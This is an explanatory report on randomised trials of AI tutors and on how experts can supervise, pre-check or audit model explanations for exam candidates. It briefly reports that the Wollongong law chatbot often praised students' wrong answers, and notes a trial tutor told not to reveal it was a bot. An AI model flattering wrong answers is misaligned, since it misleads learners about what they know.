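Guided questioning makes the student do more of the work. Suppose a candidate prices the 5% bond at 102.72 when investors require 6%. A tutor could ask what the bond would be worth if investors required exactly 5%, then whether investors who wanted a higher return would pay more or less. The candidate can reach 97.33 by elimination, and the tutor can then ask for the three discounted payments. A fluent explanation would cover the same steps, but the candidate could read it without noticing which one they couldn't do.

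Questions help less when the candidate is missing a fact. A candidate cannot work out the wording of a clause in an industrial standard or the name of a command they have never seen. It seems better to show them the fact and test them on it again later. Asher and colleagues also expect little benefit from questioning when a problem is easy or far beyond the student.

A tutor that asks questions also has to judge each reply correctly, and the Wollongong law chatbot often praised wrong answers. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, the tutor had the correct equation and a prepared explanation, and equations are easy to check. It led participants to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). Participants who corrected more of their errors this way scored higher on the test, but this may be because they were more able or more persistent.

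### ChatGPT hints after the wrong ones had been removed

ChatGPT's explanations did well in an earlier trial, but only after the researchers had filtered them. KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* describes this 2024 study by Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari of the University of California, Berkeley. When they first had ChatGPT solve algebra and statistics problems, its methods and answers were wrong about a third of the time. Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer cut the error rate to 2% or less in algebra, but only to 13% in statistics.

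They then recruited adults online to practise mathematics problems and removed ChatGPT's wrong solutions before anyone saw them. One group could open the remaining solutions as hints, another could open hints from undergraduate tutors, and a third had no hints. On a short test after the practice, the ChatGPT group improved by 17%, the human-hint group by less than 12%, and the group without hints hardly at all. The paper's title calls the gains from the two kinds of hint "equivalent", so the difference between them is best not read as evidence that ChatGPT's hints were better.

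Because of the filtering, this trial measured how much people learn from ChatGPT's correct explanations. Without it, about a third of the hints would have been wrong. The result supports an app that generates explanations in advance and discards the bad ones, but we can't infer much from it about a live tutor whose replies nobody checks. If the researchers judged solutions only by their final answers, some solutions with right answers but faulty steps may have passed the filter.

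About 120 of roughly 400 participants did not finish, and the researchers excluded them, leaving 274. The gains were therefore measured only among people who finished, all of whom were being paid.

### Better practice and worse tests in a Turkish school

A trial by Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, is the clearest case of performance in practice and learning moving in opposite directions. The Hechinger Report, which covered a 2024 draft, says that nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students took part in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints, or without AI. For each of four mathematics topics, teachers reviewed the material with the whole class, students practised for 90 minutes, and everyone took a test without AI at the end of the session.

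| Support during practice | Problems solved in practice | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more than without AI | 17% lower than without AI |
| Version that gave hints | 127% more than without AI | No difference |

Students often asked ordinary ChatGPT for the answer, which let them skip the work the practice was meant to provide. Afterwards, they did not think they had learned less. Students with the hint version believed they had done significantly better on the test, but they had not.

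The hint version is usually thought to have done no harm because it withheld answers, but the two versions also differed in accuracy. Ordinary ChatGPT answered only half of the problems correctly, and its method was wrong 42% of the time. The researchers gave the hint version the correct solutions, so some of the difference between the two groups may have come from fewer errors, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of withholding answers.

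Current models would make far fewer mistakes on high-school mathematics, which should remove much of the harm from errors, but they would give students the answer just as readily. The hint version was accurate and designed not to give away answers, yet its students learned no more than those who practised with their notes and textbook. Preventing students from copying answers seems to avoid harming their learning, but isn't enough to improve it.

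### University students preparing for a paid exam

Restricting access to the tutor had the opposite effect in a trial in Germany. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for doing well. One group had only the textbook material, another could use an AI tutor after a period of reading without it, and a third could use the tutor throughout.

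Students with access to the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the textbook. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those with restricted access, which surprised Fischer and colleagues. If the two tutor groups were the same size, the gains over the textbook group were about 0.34 SD with unrestricted access and 0.13 SD with restricted access.

This result most likely conflicts with the Turkish one because the students were doing different tasks. Students working on practice problems can copy the answers and so skip the exercise, whereas students reading a textbook chapter have no answers to copy and may understand more by asking the tutor about difficult passages. The German students also had a reward to work for. If the difference in tasks explains the conflict, free access to a tutor is less risky for a certification candidate who is reading the syllabus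 than for one who is working through a question bank.

### A purpose-built physics lesson

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues report one of the most favourable results. Each of their Harvard undergraduates took two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed class with active exercises and one with an AI tutor the researchers had built for the course. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson on a test immediately afterwards.

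Active classes are a strong comparison, because they are among the better ways to teach physics. But the tutor delivered an entire lesson that experts had planned, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about missed items. Part of the advantage may also come from students working at their own pace, which they can do when working alone with any program.

### Two years with Khanmigo

Long trials in ordinary schools have produced smaller effects. Oreopoulos and Low followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools from 2024 to 2026. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and doesn't give answers. The other grades kept their usual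 mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and practice software without a chatbot.

Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.02 SD more in the first year, which was not statistically significant, and 0.084 SD more in the second. Oreopoulos and Low summarise the effect as 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. The study measured gains on the district's regular mathematics assessment rather than a test written to match the practice, which makes a small gain more meaningful.

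Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a different figure. Khan, who founded the organisation and runs it, stresses an effect of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. Students who improved left the remedial sessions but stayed in the analysis, and only about 61% of the second-year group were still taking part. Scaling the effect up gives

0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD

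This is a reasonable estimate of what the programme did for participants, but it assumes that students who had left gained nothing from it. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 is too high. The estimate also covers the whole programme, which was mostly ordinary practice. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour on the site. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently, so the exercises alone could account for the whole effect.

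Records from the second year show that little tutoring took place. Almost every student (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts and replies such as "idk". In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but the share of sessions with a message did not detectably change.

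Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for an engaged student who wants to use it as a tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If guided questioning is worth 0.24 SD when it follows every error, and students accept it after only 17% of their errors, the expected gain is roughly

0.17 × 0.24 ≈ 0.04 SD

The two figures come from different people and tasks, so this is only an illustration. Still, it shows that a tutor can help the students who use it and have almost no effect on the average student offered it.

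A second trial in the same district comes closer to isolating the effect of the AI. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to use practice software with or without AI support. Some students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Students with AI support were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, but they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test one week later, the most encouraging gains came from combining AI support with the three-in-a-row rule, but these gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to the first exercise students had practised.

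### The University of Maryland trial and Bartanen's reply

A trial at the University of Maryland seemed to show that a tutor can harm students. In autumn 2025, the university randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI study assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same or similar courses without it. The assistant was based on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates.

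Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with access to the AI tutor. Participation on the course website, which includes quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. A later version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, adds that grades fell by 0.29 SD across all courses, but this result was only marginally significant. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

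The education professor Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so just once. The default setting gave direct answers, and only two instructors ended the term with the setting that guides students towards an answer. Bartanen therefore argues that the trial didn't test tutoring, and that such a large effect isn't believable for a tool used so rarely.

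The objection can be put in numbers. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the average effect on each of them must have been

−0.29 / 0.15 ≈ −1.9 SD

That would drop an average student to about the 3rd percentile. The same calculation for participation gives −6 SD, which is not credible. Either the assistant also affected students who never opened it, or something else caused the difference. An official assistant might have encouraged students to use other chatbots more freely, or changed how instructors taught. With only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in how they ran and graded their courses could also have contributed.

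Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few students used the assistant and that their findings don't apply to a more structured tutor. Records of students' requests support that caution. About 74% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer that there were no clear findings (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026). The university has put wider use of the assistant on hold.

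The trial is weak evidence that model tutors harm learning, and better evidence that most students may ignore an assistant their university offers, perhaps because they already have a chatbot they like.

### The Goblins study is correlational

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, released a study with more positive results in the same month. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, a mathematics website whose AI tutor can talk, write and draw on a shared whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all.

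This doesn't show that Goblins caused the difference. Students weren't randomly assigned to use it, and those who solved more problems may already have been more motivated. Teachers also decided who received which problems. Half of the students reached two problems a week, which is a high share for educational software and may be the more useful finding. Teachers set the work, and the tutor could speak to students in several languages. But only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week or more.

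### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each group of students did and what the researchers compared them with.

| Trial | How students met the tutor | Comparison | Result without the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | Questions after every error | Written explanations | 0.24 SD higher |
| Berkeley | Filtered solutions on request | Human-written hints | 17% gain, against under 12% |
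| Turkish school, ordinary ChatGPT | Answers on request | Practice without AI | 17% lower |
| Turkish school, hint version | Hints on request | Practice without AI | No difference |
| German university students | Help while reading | Textbook only | 0.23 SD higher |
| Harvard | A complete planned lesson | Active class | Gains roughly doubled |
| Khanmigo | Optional chat beside exercises | Usual remedial work | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |
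| Maryland | Optional assistant, rarely used | Same or similar courses | 0.29 to 0.37 SD lower grades |

Whether students do the thinking themselves depends on the tutor's design. Ordinary ChatGPT let the Turkish students have it do their exercises, while the Carnegie Mellon tutor gave each failed problem back to the participant. Choosing suitable problems may also help. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes a system that adjusted problem difficulty to each student. Those students scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten exam without AI, mainly because they spent more time on the work and made more attempts.

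The same tutor can look good or useless depending on the comparison group. Almost any help is better than no help. The fallible AI peer that helped physics students, for instance, was compared only with a chat about the history of physics. A textbook, a good rationale or a skilled teacher is much harder to improve on. The Carnegie Mellon comparison is the relevant one for a candidate who already owns a question bank with rationales.

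How much students use the tutor matters most in long trials, where they are free to ignore it. In the short experiments, the tutor either started the conversation or was the main activity. Oreopoulos and Low also cite Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, which was associated with gains of about 0.36 SD in a trial in Ghanaian schools. Students had two sessions a week in school, and each lesson consisted of a conversation with Rori. A human tutor can also keep tutoring going, as in the trials of LearnLM, where the tutor checked the model's messages, and Tutor CoPilot, where the tutor received advice from the model.

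Some trials have found no clear effect on learning. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a tutor with access to course materials in a university marketing course and found no significant difference in performance. Students who used it more did no better than those who used it less. At UMass Amherst, researchers compared two sections of an economics course, with 29 and 28 students. Structured use of AI raised students' confidence and engagement but had no measurable effect on exam scores. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 SD.

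Thirty-nine meta-analyses have pooled studies of AI in education, and every one reports substantial benefits. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 14 of them by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana. He found serious flaws, including impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. One of the underlying studies gave nursing students three hours a week with an instructor using AI and compared them to students who had no study sessions, so it mostly measured the effect of studying.

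O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education were specifically for research on its benefits, which discourages researchers from submitting disappointing results. Averaging published studies will then overstate the benefits, however many studies are included. O'Neill's own analysis, limited to better-designed experiments, is far less favourable so far.

### What the gains would mean in an exam

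None of these trials tested certification or licensing candidates. The German students come closest, since they were adults studying set material for an exam with a reward for good results. Certification candidates have more reason to use a tutor seriously than 13-year-olds in a remedial class. They also study for longer and face a test that someone else has written, whereas most of the gains above were measured on short tests soon after practice.

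A gain in SD can be expressed as a change in the pass rate. In a group of candidates whose average score is exactly the pass mark, half pass. If a tutor raised their scores by 0.24 SD, as guided questioning did on closely related problems, about 59% would pass. With a gain of 0.07 SD, the middle of the Khanmigo range, about 53% would pass. Either gain would barely change the chance of passing for candidates far above or below the pass mark.

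A provider of practice questions could test this directly by randomly offering candidates either its usual rationales or guided questioning, with equal study time, and comparing pass rates. It would need about 480 candidates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 59%. For a rise to 53%, it would need more than 4,000 in each, which only the largest exam programmes could recruit.

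## What should human educators do themselves?

A certification provider's experts can approve each message before a student sees it, teach students themselves with suggestions from a model, check a bank of explanations in advance, or let the model work alone and read a sample of its output. Approving messages and teaching take up an expert's time in every conversation, but the time needed to check a bank or a sample doesn't depend on how many students use the tutor.

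### Approving every message: the LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. Google, which built the LearnLM model, ran the trial in May and June 2025 with Eedi, whose mathematics website the schools already used. When a pupil got the first question of a short unit wrong, the website offered help. For 91 pupils, the help was a hint written in advance for the wrong option they had chosen. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned to have one of 17 experienced teachers either write the messages or supervise LearnLM.

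A supervising teacher could approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's drafts, and had to revise it until they were happy to send it as their own. The model's prompt included the correct answer, an explanation of it and the pupil's likely misconception.

| Help received | Corrected the original mistake | Got any question in the unit right afterwards | Got the first question of the next unit right |
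|---|---|---|---|
| Static hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Performance on the next unit is the best test of learning, because the other two columns include a second attempt at a question the pupil had just discussed. Supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of the human tutors on this measure, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Its 10-point lead over static hints is more certain. However, pupils who cancelled a chat received a hint instead and were counted in the hint group, which may have made the hints look less effective than they were.

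The teachers approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no changes or with edits of one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They changed 926 drafts in all. The most common reason was pacing (44.3% of edits), typically because the draft continued with questions after the pupil had found the answer. Another 33.6% of edits improved clarity, and 19.5% adjusted the tone. Only five drafts (0.1%) contained factual errors. One gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and another gave a pupil's chosen option as "certain" when it was "impossible".

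In this trial, the teachers made about 80 pacing edits for every false statement they corrected, so their main contribution was judging when a pupil had had enough.

### Would a supervisor notice a rare error?

The figure of 0.1% may be too low. After the trial, the team searched for errors only in the 926 drafts that teachers had changed, not in the 2,691 they had approved as written. Any error a teacher overlooked would be among the approved drafts. If teachers caught a share *c* of the errors, then

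estimated number of errors = 5 / *c*

There were about six errors if they caught 80% of them, and 25, or 0.7% of all drafts, if they caught 20%. The trial gives no value for *c*.

Teachers may not keep checking drafts carefully before approving them. Each teacher handled about 213 drafts on average, and at least 12 of the 17 corrected no factual errors. Someone who has approved 200 sound messages has little reason to read the next one closely. Expecting errors seems to help people find them. The engineering students who were told to look for mistakes accepted few wrong solutions, while the statistics learners, who were busy with practice problems, reported few of their chatbot's errors. This contrast is only suggestive, because the tasks were very different and neither group consisted of expert tutors.

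Time pressure is another concern. Because the teachers had switched between supervising and tutoring, the LearnLM Team measured speed separately, in a small simulation with six tutors and six colleagues posing as pupils. With LearnLM, a tutor could handle about 41 sessions an hour, compared with 35 alone. A typical session had about eight turns, which leaves

3,600 seconds / (41 × 8) ≈ 11 seconds per turn

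That may be enough to check the one-line questions LearnLM was instructed to write, but not a paragraph about drug interactions or the three discounted payments in the bond item.

A provider could measure its supervisors' attention by planting errors in some drafts, blocking those drafts from reaching students, and counting how many of the errors the supervisors catch. If the share they catch falls during a shift, the shift is too long or the supervisor has too many conversations open.

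### Suggestions for a human tutor

With Tutor CoPilot, a human tutor runs the conversation. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, then use one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024) tested the tool in spring 2024 with a company that tutors by text chat, randomly giving some of its tutors access. The analysis covers 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 of a school district in the southern United States.

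Pupils passed the short test required to finish each lesson in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool, compared with 62% when the tutor did not. Among lower-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, level with that of higher-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and less often gave generic praise. In interviews, some tutors said the suggestions were too advanced for the pupils and needed simplifying.

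The researchers estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points. Since access alone raised it by four points, tutors probably used it in fewer than a third of sessions.

The evidence for lasting learning is weaker. Wang and colleagues originally planned to judge the tool by an end-of-year mathematics test, but switched to the lesson tests because pupils kept moving between tutors with and without the tool. They found no significant effect on the end-of-year test, and estimate that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 SD.

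Tutor CoPilot costs about $20 per tutor a year, which is little compared with the tutor's pay. But the tutor must still be paid, so it makes human tutoring better without making it much cheaper. It also relies on the tutor to reject bad suggestions, and the study doesn't report how many were wrong. Any adult tutor can check a suggestion about multiplying by ten, but in a certification course, the inexperienced instructors who have the most to gain from suggestions are also the least likely to spot a false one.

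### Writing down what experts do

Instructors also write teaching guidance for new colleagues and for model prompts, and a model may be able to do some of this writing. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 short tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to a pupil's mistake. They asked it to work out the steps behind the experts' decisions, then compared its account with a three-step framework that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

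They then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics, gave each person one of these guides or no guide, and asked them each to reply to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were.

| Guidance given to novices | Average shortfall compared with experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
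| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written from the conversations | −0.09 |

GPT-4o's guide was better than the interview framework only when the model was given examples of the experts' teaching. Experts seem to find it easier to show good teaching than to describe it. So a provider could ask its best instructors to respond to real candidates' mistakes, have a model draft a guide from those responses, and let the instructors correct it.

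With GPT-4o's guide, the novices' replies were significantly more caring than with the interview framework, but not significantly more useful. The guide told tutors to acknowledge the student's effort and end with encouragement. Such advice needs care in a prompt, since the Wollongong law chatbot already praised wrong answers too readily. The study did not measure pupils' learning or factual accuracy.

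### Checking explanations in advance

If an expert reads each stored explanation once, every candidate benefits. Reading the explanations for a bank of 1,000 items, at three minutes each, would take 50 hours. At £35.29 an hour, the average UK online tutoring rate that the LearnLM Team uses, this would cost about £1,760, or £1.76 per candidate if 1,000 candidates use the bank. Specialists in tax law or anaesthesia charge more and may need longer, but the cost per candidate would still be low.

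An expert who checks written explanations before students see them has time to consult the textbook, ask a colleague about a doubtful case, or return to it the next day. This makes advance checking the most thorough of the four arrangements, but it has to be repeated when the syllabus or the law changes.

However, a stored explanation can't answer a follow-up question. In the LearnLM trial, static hints were much less effective than a conversation at getting pupils to correct a mistake. The hints did better on the next unit, where they came within 4.6 points of the human tutors, a gap that could be due to chance. They were also only brief prompts to reflect on a misconception, so a good question bank with full rationales might do better.

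### Auditing a model that works alone

When a model answers candidates directly, experts can still estimate how often it is wrong. The provider stores every explanation, draws some at random, and has an expert check them. Suppose the expert reads 300 and finds no fault. If the true fault rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

With *p* = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A tutor with a fault rate above 1% would therefore pass such an audit less than one time in 20, so the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For other sample sizes, a good approximation is

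upper limit ≈ 3 / number of explanations checked

An expert would have to read about 3,000 explanations without finding a fault to show that the fault rate is below 0.1%. If the expert finds one fault in 300 explanations, the upper limit on the rate is about 1.6%, and with five faults it is about 3.5%. These limits assume that the expert notices every fault. If the expert notices only half of them, finding none in 300 explanations shows only that the rate is below 2%.

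The sample must include items that the tutor answered correctly. In the earlier example of 200 items, an expert who read only the explanations for wrong answers would miss all 27 faulty explanations for correct answers.

A purely random sample has the opposite weakness, because it contains few wrong answers. If the tutor is right 95% of the time, only about 15 of the 300 explanations will accompany wrong answers. Even if reviewers find no faults in those 15, the fault rate for explanations of wrong answers could still be as high as about 20%. It is better to sample explanations of right and wrong answers separately and weight the results by how common each group is.

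High average accuracy can also hide a topic that the tutor gets wrong. If one clause of a standard accounts for 0.5% of explanations and the tutor gets it wrong every time, a random sample of 300 explanations has a 22% chance of including none about that clause. Experts should therefore read extra explanations on new rules and on topics candidates complain about, but leave these out of the accuracy estimate because they aren't a random sample.

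Even an audited tutor can give students wrong explanations. One with a 1% fault rate will produce about 1,000 faulty explanations in every 100,000, so the provider needs a way to correct the ones it finds and notify the candidates who read them.

| Arrangement | Error control | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each message | Catches errors before the student sees them, if the supervisor is attentive | About £0.86 a session | A short wait, and only when a supervisor is on duty |
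| A human tutor receives suggestions | Depends on the tutor's own knowledge | The tutor's pay plus about $20 a year | That of a human tutor |
| Experts check a bank beforehand | The most thorough, but doesn't cover follow-up questions | About £1,760 for 1,000 explanations | Immediate |
| The model works alone, with audits | Measures the fault rate but doesn't block individual errors | Less than half a penny a session, plus about £530 for an audit of 300 | Immediate, at any hour |

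The session costs come from the LearnLM simulation, where a human tutor working alone cost just under £1. Supervision saved only about 14%, because the supervisor's time still makes up nearly all of the cost. The bank and audit costs assume three minutes per explanation.

### Should anyone use a tutor without supervision?

Many educators want a person to stay involved. Ngo and colleagues stopped short of recommending o3 as a replacement for human educators. In June 2026, Kenney reported in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that tutors in England feared a lack of human oversight in the government's planned AI tutoring programme. For licensing exams, the concern extends beyond marks, because a nurse who learns a false reason for withholding a drug may pass the exam and later apply that reasoning to a patient.

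However, supervision is often unavailable. The English programme is meant for pupils whose families can't afford a private tutor, and the government hopes to reach up to 450,000 of them. At the pace of the LearnLM simulation, supervising one session a week for each pupil would take tutors nearly 11,000 hours a week. A certification candidate studying alone at night has no supervisor either, so for that candidate an unsupervised model should be compared with a printed rationale or no feedback at all.

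A rough calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that sound explanations raise a candidate's later score by *g* percentage points compared with no explanation, and that faulty ones leave it about 35 points lower than sound ones would, as in the statistics experiment. If a share *e* of the tutor's explanations is faulty, then

net gain ≈ *g* − 35 × *e*

If *g* is 4 points, as in the Carnegie Mellon comparison of explanations with answers alone, the tutor helps on average as long as fewer than about 11% of its explanations are faulty. If *g* is 1 point, the limit is about 3%. These figures come from different people and tasks, and *g* is very uncertain. But they suggest that an unsupervised tutor with a fault rate near 1% is probably better than nothing, while one with a rate of 10% may not be. Beginners also lose more from each error than the average learner does.

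Human tutors make mistakes too, but neither trial reports how often, and the LearnLM Team gives no error count for the messages that teachers wrote themselves. The nearest evidence is the error rate in official answer keys, such as the 2 wrong answers in 73 that McGee and colleagues found. That rate covers answers rather than explanations, so it can't be compared directly with a model's fault rate.

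Human teaching also varies in quality. Without Tutor CoPilot, pupils of the lower-rated tutors had a pass rate six percentage points below average, and Wang and colleagues note that tutors at the company often sent scripted replies such as "Please try again." A fair test would have human tutors and a model explain the same exam items, and have experts grade the explanations without knowing which came from the model.

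In the LearnLM trial, teachers checked every message from the model before pupils saw it. They changed about a quarter of the drafts, or roughly two in each session, and nobody knows how pupils would have done without those changes. The results therefore don't establish that AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own, although FutureEd's *Research Notes* says they suggest it.

### Official guidance

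In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, covers tutors sold to schools and colleges. It expects these products to:

- record prompts and responses
- start with hints, and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt
- avoid flattery and unjustified confidence
- undergo testing before each new version is released

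The records would give auditors what they need. A certification tutor that explains an item after the candidate has answered it would also comply with the rule on full solutions. However, the standards set no minimum for factual accuracy, so a tutor could meet every specific requirement on hints, tone and record-keeping and still give wrong explanations. Suppliers must still have evidence for any claims they make about what their products can do.

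Under the standards, developers should also not give products names or characters that suggest a person. In the LearnLM trial, which predated this update, the model had a tutor's name and instructions not to reveal it was a bot. Pupils knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, but not which sessions involved it.

Ministers have consistently presented AI as an aid to teachers. In *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament, Bailey (2026) says AI should "enhance not replace" high-quality teaching. In November, another minister, Paul Waugh, said schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). The government is also trying out AI tutoring tools, so it presumably distinguishes them from general chatbots.

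Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the Department for Education plans to certify educational products against safety requirements, and could legally require companies to take part if too few join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026).

England's exam regulator is more worried about students' effort than about wrong explanations. Its head, Ian Bauckham, called "outsourcing" student thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential (Tes, *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools*, 2026). Rules written for schools mostly don't cover an adult who pastes practice questions into an ordinary chatbot at home, so a certification provider has to set its own accuracy standard.

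### Where an expert's time does most good

Suppose a provider with a 1,000-item bank can pay for 100 hours of expert time. At three minutes per explanation, experts would need 50 hours to check every stored explanation and another 15 to audit 300 live ones. Both jobs should come before approving individual messages, because they benefit every candidate. In the same 65 hours, supervisors working at the pace of the LearnLM simulation could cover about 2,700 sessions, or fewer than three for each of 1,000 candidates.

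Educators should spend the other 35 hours on decisions that a model can't safely make alone. An expert has to settle cases where the model's answer differs from the answer key, and write or approve the key for any question that a model generates. A second reader should check questions on professional ethics, recent changes in the law and patient safety.

Instructors should spend some of their time with candidates. An instructor can see when a candidate has failed the same kind of item five times or has stopped replying to the tutor's questions, and change the approach. The LearnLM teachers made far more edits based on this kind of judgement than edits to correct facts.
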